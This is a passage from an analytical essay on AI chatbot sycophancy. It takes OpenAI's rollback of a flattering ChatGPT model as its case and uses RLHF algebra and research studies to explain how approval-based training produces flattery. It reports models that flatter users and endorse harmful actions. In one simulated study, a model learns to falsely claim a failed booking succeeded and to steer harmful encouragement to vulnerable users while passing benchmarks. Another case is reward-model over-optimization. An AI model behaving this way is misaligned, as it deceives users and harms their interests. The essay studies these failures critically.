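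Suppose a man pastes a chapter of his novel into a chatbot every Sunday for two years, and the chatbot praises each one. He clicks thumbs-up, renews his subscription, and says in a survey that he is very satisfied. He does not know that the chatbot praises almost every manuscript. If he found out, he would be furious about the two years he could have spent improving the book. Every long-term measure of his satisfaction is excellent, but he does not endorse what he has been getting.

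Suppose a woman is about to read a eulogy for her father. The service starts in ten minutes, so it is too late to rewrite anything. She asks the chatbot to tell her only what is good about the text because she needs the courage to read it. She knows the chatbot will be kind whatever she has written. Her preference is very short-term, and she has thought about it for perhaps a minute, but she may stand by it for the rest of her life.

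Waiting often improves a person's judgement, because moods pass, novelty wears off, and the flaws in a bad plan may become clear. But it can also make judgement worse. The novelist may stop showing chapters to friends whose comments now seem harsh, and so lose the people who could have told him the truth.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025, Altman used the language of short-term and long-term preferences to describe social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI. He wrote that their algorithms understand people's short-term preferences very well, but keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preference. Since people scroll every night for years, that long-term preference must be something they hold despite their behaviour, such as a wish to have spent the evening differently, rather than a pattern in the behaviour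 itself. In this passage, "long-term" therefore means something close to "endorsed". A company that took it to mean "lasting" would measure how long users keep coming back, and an addictive feed would score very well.

In August, a few days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, Altman wrote on X that heavy reliance on ChatGPT could be fine if people got good advice, moved towards their own goals, and grew more satisfied with their lives over the years. He thought it would be bad if users believed they felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were being nudged, without knowing it, away from their longer-term well-being, however they defined that. It would also be bad if a user wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to.

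The novelist would pass a test of long-term satisfaction, but he fails Altman's test because his contentment depends on something he doesn't know. The user who wants to cut down and can't is like the smoker who wants to quit. Altman also let users define their own well-being, so his standard of welfare is partly a matter of preference. His statement fits the idea of endorsed preference better than any other the company made about the episode and its aftermath. But it came more than three months after the rollback and concerned reliance on ChatGPT in general, so it is weak evidence about why OpenAI withdrew HH.

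### The August account of what ChatGPT is for

On 4 August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that after the April update the model sometimes said "what sounded nice instead of what was actually helpful". The company now wanted to measure long-term usefulness, not only whether users "liked the answer in the moment". It also proposed to care less about time spent and clicks, and more about whether people did what they came to do.

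That last measure works well for a user who wants to fix a spreadsheet, but less well against flattery. A user who wanted reassurance about her restaurant plan would report that she had done what she came for. So would a user who wanted to find out whether the plan was sound, because she believes that she has found out.

In the same post, OpenAI still treated return visits as a sign of usefulness, although people had returned more often to HH, the model it had just described as unhelpful. It argued that its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe long term. Even if that is true, habit and flattery can also lead people to subscribe, so a subscription does not necessarily show that ChatGPT helped. OpenAI has since made a more careful commitment in the Model Spec, where it says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, and not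 for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying that standard requires some way to tell beneficial time from non-beneficial time, which cannot be done from a record of hours alone.

The August post ends with what OpenAI calls its one test: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" The test depends on how a person who cares about the user would feel, not on the user's own preferences, and such a person usually cares about the user's welfare. A mother who read HH's praise for her daughter's decision to stop taking medication would be horrified, even if her daughter was pleased. The test therefore gives the right answer in the cases that alarmed people most.

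But an onlooker's feeling of reassurance can be as mistaken as a user's approval. A father might feel reassured when a chatbot steers his adult son away from a career in music, even though the son has weighed the risks and wants to try. OpenAI seems to have had this danger in mind, since elsewhere in the post it promised "guiding—not deciding". If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons without giving her an answer. This is the closest OpenAI comes in its three posts to helping users form preferences they endorse, but none of the posts refers to what users would approve of on reflection.

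OpenAI also announced that it would use a pop-up during long sessions to ask users whether it is a good time for a break. Users answer by choosing between two buttons, one of which reads "Keep chatting". A user who clicks it may have thought about whether to go on, or may simply be continuing out of the habit that the pop-up was meant to interrupt.

### Who can now stop a launch

In its most important change of procedure, OpenAI promised on 2 May to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch and to treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking a launch because of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, its own testers' objections could have stopped the launch of HH.

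OpenAI then relies largely on its staff's judgement. It says its expert testers have absorbed the Model Spec, but that their work also involves "judgment and taste". It did not specify who makes the final decision, how many testers have to object, how definite their unease must be, or on what grounds a manager may overrule them.

There are good reasons to give these testers a veto. Like the users who mocked HH, they can show a model a plan they know is terrible. They also compare many versions, so they notice changes in manner that someone using one version for the first time would miss. But they are few, and their tastes may differ from those of 500 million people. A designer who dislikes effusive language could mistake warmth for flattery and block a model that many users would want after careful thought. Testers can check whether praise matches a plan's merits, but they are less able to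 judge what a lonely user in another country would, on reflection, want from a conversation.

OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models and comment before launch. These users could explain their reactions in words, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't allow, but people who volunteer to test chatbots are probably not typical. In its first post, OpenAI had talked about exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. It had also talked about giving people more control, such as a choice of personalities, because no single default could suit everyone. By August, OpenAI had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on criteria for judging long conversations, and was assembling an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. Professional judgement about welfare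 is a better guide than a user's own ratings when that user is in crisis, but it has less authority over whether a poet should hear encouragement or criticism.

The company also promised tests for sycophancy and better measurement of how closely its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) published a set of such tests eleven months later in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. OpenAI says the set uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the document's requirements as possible, and that it also assesses sycophancy separately. The company reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but acknowledged that part of the gain came from judging old models by recent rules. These tests would make a model like HH easier to detect, but a high score means that a model follows OpenAI's written rules, not that users would endorse its behavior.

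Outsiders can't easily check whether the veto works, because OpenAI need not mention a blocked launch in its release notes. According to the notes, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI again reversed itself quickly, but this time in response to a metric, so the case does not test its promise to act on qualitative signals even when metrics look good.

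### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, which has much the same purpose as the Model Spec, and issued a new version in January 2026. In it, Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude for some tasks, such as writing code they could not write themselves, but considers it very important whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. It also considers whether Claude can reasonably infer that a form of dependence is against the person's long-term interest. Anthropic thus treats endorsement and long-term interest as separate matters, whereas OpenAI wrote only of the "long-term" in its posts.

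Anthropic openly appeals to what users would endorse on reflection, but it applies that test to reliance. It states its rule against sycophancy and flattery separately, and that rule does not depend on what the user would endorse.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in substance on reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. Users cannot override this section because OpenAI placed it at root level, which replaced platform level. A widower might talk to a chatbot every evening, understand what it is, and have decided that these conversations are good for him. Under Anthropic's wording, his considered view counts in favour of continuing, though Claude should also help him find other support. Under OpenAI's rule, he can still have the conversations,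 but the model must avoid deepening his reliance, whatever his considered view.

Anthropic's test is harder to apply because Claude usually sees only a request and has to guess what the person would think of it on reflection. For example, someone who doesn't want to learn programming and a student paying for a programming course might ask for a finished program in the same words.

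## Why training on approval produces flattery

A written rule, such as one in the Model Spec, changes a model's behaviour only as far as training rewards following it. HH's training also rewarded responses that users were likely to rate well. Simple algebra shows how this can produce a flattering model even if none of its developers want one.

### A reward with two parts

The weighted sum of signals from earlier has a simpler version with two parts. Let P, the primary reward, combine everything except thumbs feedback, and let T be the score based on thumbs feedback. Then

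R = (1 − w)·P + w·T,

where w is the weight on thumbs feedback, between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about her restaurant plan. A candid reply has a P of 0.70 and a T of 0.60, while a flattering reply has a P of 0.50 and a T of 0.85. The candid reply's total score is 0.70 − 0.10w and the flattering reply's is 0.50 + 0.35w. These are equal when 0.45w = 0.20, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 0.44. This can happen even though users in this example don't dislike candour, because they like flattery more.

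Training does not simply switch the model to whichever reply scores higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, partly because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike anything it learned from. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

(average R under π) − τ·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π gives to possible responses differ from those that π₀ gives. This problem has an exact solution:

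π(y) = π₀(y)·e^(R(y)/τ) / Z,

where y is a response and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For a choice between two replies, Z cancels out, which leaves

odds of flattery after training = odds before training × e^((R_flattering − R_candid)/τ).

The table applies this to the restaurant example, with even odds at the start and a penalty strength of 0.05.

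| Weight on thumbs feedback (w) | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply | Flattery's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.605 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.815 | 98% |

Flattery becomes common well before it earns the higher reward. When thumbs feedback has a weight of 0.3, the candid reply still earns more, but the model flatters about one time in five, compared with one time in fifty without thumbs feedback. A company could therefore add a thumbs signal with a modest weight, confirm that candid replies still score higher, and release a model that its users find much more flattering than the last one.

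Whether training has amplified flattery depends on which model is the baseline. The starting model in this example flatters half the time, so training at a weight of 0.3 reduces flattery. But the company's users never used the starting model. They would compare the new version with the previous release, and if that release was trained without thumbs feedback, they would see a tenfold increase in flattery.

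The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters and how strong the penalty is. If the model starts out flattering 10% of the time, a weight of 0.6 raises that to 31%, compared with 80% for a model that starts at 50%. If the penalty is ten times as strong, the same weight raises the share from 50% to only 53%.

OpenAI has not published its weights, the strength of any penalty or the habits of the model it started from, and nobody can work these out from HH's behaviour alone. In the example, a weight of 0.3 on a starting model that already flattered 94% of the time would end up flattering about 81% of the time, almost the same as a weight of 0.6 on an even-handed one. The algebra shows that thumbs feedback could have made HH flattering, which is compatible with OpenAI's account, but not how much of HH's flattery came from that feedback.

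### When training amplifies a bias

A real model can write countless responses to a prompt, and they differ in much more than candour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training that Ouyang and colleagues used. Shapira and his co-authors consider prompts in which a user states or implies a false belief, and they count a response as sycophantic if it agrees. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. For a given prompt, the change in the rate of agreement is

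Cov₀(A, e^(R/τ)) / Z,

where Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's own responses. So training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(R/τ) than correcting ones.

When the penalty is strong, training changes the model only gently, and this condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Sycophancy rises if agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. When the penalty is weak, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring responses, and the direction can reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every correcting response earns 0.6, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0.4 and the tenth is charming enough to earn 1.0. Agreeing responses then average only 0.46. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with a penalty strength of 1 lowers agreement slightly, to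 47%. A penalty strength of 0.05 raises it to more than 99%, although a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect it to fall.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias toward agreement to the people who compare responses. Their measure is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, taken over all pairs in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If this average is positive, a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly will give agreement the higher average reward. If the fit is imperfect, the average has to exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's errors for this to follow.

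Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without producing this bias. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model learns to favour correction on average. The overall win rate in side-by-side tests is therefore a poor guide to what a model would learn from the same choices.

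To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues added incorrect hints to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

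The reward models favoured the truth on most of these prompts, but the prompts were quiz questions with known answers. People who complained about HH mostly objected to its praise for plans and decisions. These are harder to mark as right or wrong, and the proportion could be quite different for them.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to favour a response that agrees with it, while an independent rater may know the belief is wrong. This bears directly on ChatGPT's thumbs feedback, since the person who clicks thumbs-up is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt.

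Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = τ·log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that number is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(R/τ) for agreeing and correcting responses. They prove that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of whatever else training taught.

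In the restaurant example with a weight of 0.6, the penalty is 0.07, equal to the gap between the two rewards, and it reduces flattery from 80% to the original 50%. With a weight of 0.3, the penalty is zero because training has already reduced flattery below its starting level. The correction would therefore not help a company whose new release flattered 21% of the time, even if its last release did so only 2% of the time. The correction also needs a program that can reliably detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty on agreement did reduce sycophancy.

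### How much flattery human raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence that raters favour agreement. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, took 15,000 pairs of responses that crowd workers had compared for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, then used a statistical model to predict from the labels which response the worker had chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped.

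In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and scored replies to them with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A convincing sycophantic reply beat a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The bare corrections may therefore have scored badly partly because they were unhelpful. The sycophantic replies also had an advantage, because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

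Using this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly gave warmer feedback on arguments users said they liked, the kind of sycophancy most similar to HH's. It also repeated users' mistakes more often. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, repeated mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so approval could not have been its only source.

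Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) analyzed the same Anthropic dataset and two others in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They objected that studies of sycophancy often count all agreement as sycophantic, even when the user is right. They built an automated grader that first checks whether the user's claim is sound and then whether the response should have challenged it. The grader agreed with human experts about 92% of the time.

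In Anthropic's data, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on responses to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter because they generally enjoy flattery.

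Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding appropriate agreement can also produce sycophancy. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, but a model may learn that agreement itself is rewarded and so agree with users who are wrong. A company could therefore train a sycophantic model on ratings that were nearly all sensible.

The averages also hide large differences. When users made unsound claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the overall gap also grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. The difference between datasets fits the conjecture that people judge answers to their own questions more leniently, and it concerns the kind of conversation in which HH alarmed people most. This evidence is only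 suggestive, because the three datasets also differ in their users, their questions and what raters were asked to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the human choices, but they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using only scores from an automated judge. They selected 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had another model write marking instructions for each. For social harmony, the judge's instructions were to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value they also trained a version under instructions that favoured its opposite. Models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The effect is small, and it went in both directions when the researchers picked values at random. But the scoring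 involved no human approval, so a company that stopped using thumbs feedback could still train flattery into a model through its own idea of supportiveness. That might help explain why GG was already flattering.

A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. These results make OpenAI's remark about memory and sycophancy more plausible. But the profiles were synthetic and the messages were written to invite agreement, so the figures do not show how often memory has this effect on real users.

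### Clicks as a training target

The raters in Anthropic's dataset were paid crowd workers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the approval comes from users. Language models played the users and gave the feedback; using real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and about 128,000 starting scenarios. In some, the user talked about a personal problem as if to a therapist. In others, the user wanted to book a ticket, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised a political question. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the responses that received a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated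 model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and it agreed with political opinions, however extreme. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This lie has the same cause as flattery, since users gave their ratings before they could find out that the booking had failed.

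These simulated users all rewarded harmful responses, which is unrealistic. So Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations again with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that looked at average ratings or sampled a few conversations would probably miss the harmful ones.

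Ordinary tests might not catch this targeting either. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and their harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised could miss it too unless they include vulnerable users.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data also had limited success. In the booking conversations, this stopped the trained model from making false claims about the booking, but it learned instead to talk users out of their trips, for instance with questions such as whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

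The study shows what training can do if some users reward bad behaviour. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it. The targeting result means that such users need not be common for training to have this effect, which makes it easier to accept the assumption that they exist.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team used real users' reactions to train models that predict, among other things, whether someone will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting. In a small study, the thumbs-up predictions agreed well with the team's main reward model, which it had trained on annotators' choices. The predictions also rose steadily over several versions, so they looked like a good way to measure progress.

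The team nevertheless concluded that such models are "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and click only on the final answer, so a model trained on clicks learns to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant.
- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people are exchanging thanks and pleasantries, so the click becomes associated with flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
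- Some activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, have very different ratios of positive to negative clicks, so a model can predict a click by recognising the activity without judging the response.
- A user who was already happy earlier in the conversation is more likely to click, whatever the latest response is like.

The point about endings suggests that training can reward flattery for a thumbs-up it didn't cause. A user might give a thumbs-up because ChatGPT fixed her spreadsheet, and training then reinforces the compliment in its final message. In that case she never approved of the flattery, even in the moment, so whether she would endorse it on reflection is irrelevant. Nie and colleagues give no figures for any of the four biases, so it is unclear how much of the problem this explains.

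Meta kept the thumbs-up model in a smaller role, as one of the scores used to rank sample responses for later training. The team was cautious partly because of problems with its twelfth version. A reward model based on user conversations scored that version's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but a similar model based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The new version had learned to score well on the reward model without pleasing users, and it also used far more emojis. The report does not attribute this failure to thumbs feedback, so the failure is evidence about over-optimizing learned rewards in general.

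Nie and colleagues wanted to increase engagement, and they rejected direct training on clicks because it was a poor way to do so. They did not ask whether engaging conversations were good for users. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, did train directly on a user signal, predicted Love Reactions, which reduced helpfulness and safety as described earlier. Both groups agree that such signals have side effects, but they disagree about whether giving the signal a small enough weight can contain them.

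### Engagement without benefit

Usage figures also helped OpenAI choose HH, but they can rise without users getting more out of the product. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, when she may have been hoping that he would take it away.

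Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so these preferences are similar to endorsed ones. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, system 1 carries on to the next without thinking with probability p. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 still wants more after each item with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. An item that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and for every item the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

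From these assumptions, a session contains 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average and p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. Its expected length L and the user's considered utility U are therefore

L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 1.6, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5. The user sees five items she wants and one she doesn't, and U is 2. The company then makes its content more compulsive, raising p to 0.75. She now sees three unwanted items, so the session grows from six items to eight while U falls to zero. If the company instead makes its content more rewarding, so that she sees seven items she wants and one she doesn't, the session also grows to eight items but U rises to 3.2, so session lengths alone would not show which change the company had made.

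In this model, system 2 also decides whether to open the app. If p rises any further in the compulsive case, U becomes negative and the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. A company that kept increasing engagement in small steps would see only rising engagement until those users left.

Flattery might work like the chips if a compliment at the end of each reply keeps people typing. But the employees who described the A/B test reported that users came back to HH more often, not that they stayed longer. Under the model's assumptions, coming back is system 2's choice, so the result would suggest that users who thought ahead expected HH to be worth their time. The model leaves out that people also open apps out of habit.

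In the model, users also know how valuable the content is on average. A novelist who gets praise for every chapter overestimates how much the chatbot is helping his book, so he would choose to keep returning even after system 2 deliberation. People can approve of something they would not endorse because of either impulse or ignorance, and the model covers only impulse. A pop-up asking the novelist whether he needs a break would not correct his overestimate.

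Research on social media offers a partial check on whether what people engage with differs from what they prefer on reflection. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement, would have shown, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

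The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, but Milli and colleagues found that users, when asked, did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

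This result supports Kleinberg and colleagues, but it does not apply directly to thumbs feedback. Milli and colleagues compared people's behaviour with their answers about single tweets they had just read, and a thumbs-up resembles those answers more than it resembles time on the site. A third timeline, built from the tweets people said they valued most, contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more tweets that matched readers' own political views. If chatbot users answer in the same way, a company that asks people what they want instead of counting visits could still end up with a model that agrees with them too much.

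## Experiments on how people respond to flattering chatbots

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reward flattery most directly when users like being flattered. To test whether they do, researchers have given people chatbots that agree with them to different degrees. Each experiment offers evidence on whether participants preferred the flattering chatbot and whether it gave them what they wanted. The second question is harder to answer because researchers usually choose the outcomes they measure and seldom ask participants what they wanted.

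### Advice about personal conflicts

The fullest evidence comes from people seeking advice about a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, three sets of prompts. They counted the replies that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, since the researchers' chart shows each model's difference from the human rate. The next 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues used only posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and the models still took the poster's side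 in 51% of cases. In a third set of prompts, the models endorsed 47% of harmful actions, which included forging a former supervisor's signature.

These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position. A typical model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 ordinary requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions. A model that usually took no position, but sided with the user whenever it took one, would therefore score very high.

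Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomized experiments. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post. Readers had blamed the post's author, but GPT-4o had not. Participants didn't know the readers' verdict, and saw a reply that either endorsed the author's behaviour or agreed with the readers. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

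| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

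In the live chats, the endorsing chatbot made people about 25% more certain that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the conflict. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality, said they were 13% more likely to return, and trusted its competence and integrity more. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of the participants who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

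Cheng and colleagues' October 2025 preprint, which has the same title, did not include the experiment on the reply's supposed source. In that experiment, people trusted a reply less and rated it lower if they thought an AI had written it, but its effect on their judgement was not detectably weaker.

Participants clearly preferred the flattering chatbot to one that disapproved of them. Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* quotes a stronger conclusion from the preprint, a "clear user preference for AI that provides unconditional validation". The experiments don't fully support that conclusion because they did not offer a balanced chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. Without a balanced chatbot for comparison, it is also unclear whether the effects on judgement arose because endorsement made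 people surer of themselves, disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both.

It is less clear whether the flattery served participants, since Cheng and colleagues report no measure of what they wanted from the advice. In the imagined disputes, anyone who wanted to know how others saw her behaviour got the wrong answer. But in the live chats nobody had established who was at fault, and being less willing to apologise is not always a bad result. For example, a woman who left a friend off a guest list because he gets drunk and insults people may be right not to apologise.

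Participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the researchers had set it up to take the participants' side. Many apparently mistook its agreement for an outside opinion and, if they had wanted one, didn't realize they hadn't received it.

### Choosing between flattering and neutral chatbots

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o that had the same instructions on tone. One supported the user's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and one raised counterarguments. In one experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version about a situation of their own, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with.

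Each participant tried all the versions, which an ordinary A/B test doesn't allow, and then chose one. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, well above the third expected by chance. Nearly half of the participants chose a chatbot that did not flatter them.

People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Participants therefore seem to have wanted different things, and many could tell which chatbot provided them.

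Ibrahim and colleagues also asked a separate group of 228 people what kinds of help they valued from an AI and from someone close to them. Participants valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from either, but cared much more about getting emotional support and recognition of their strengths from people. When 391 others discussed a situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support, recognition and certainty, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. Flattery thus raised ratings mainly for the kinds of help that people had said they would rather get from those close to them. People may still find that they like comfort from a chatbot, even if they had not expected to.

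Most experiments last less than an hour, but Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about doubtful decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Throughout, people with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards, and were more inclined to act on the advice than people with the neutral one. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot.

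This is evidence against Kelsey Piper's suggestion that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. It isn't decisive, because participants earned a bonus for finishing, which gave them a reason to put up with a chatbot that had begun to annoy them. The shared instructions on tone probably also made the sycophantic version less gushing than HH.

After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. They spent no less time with other people, and their general mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. If the effect is real, users' ratings of the chatbot would not reveal it, because someone who finds her friends a little less satisfying has no particular reason to suspect the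 chatbot.

### Political opinions and self-image

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots, which validated their beliefs, to disagreeable ones, which challenged them. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

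The flattering chatbot served participants badly if they wanted a fair account of an issue, and their belief that it was unbiased would have kept them from noticing. It may have given what they wanted to those who only meant to rehearse a position they had already thought through. Stronger or more certain opinions are not harmful in themselves, and certainty is overconfidence only when it goes beyond the evidence.

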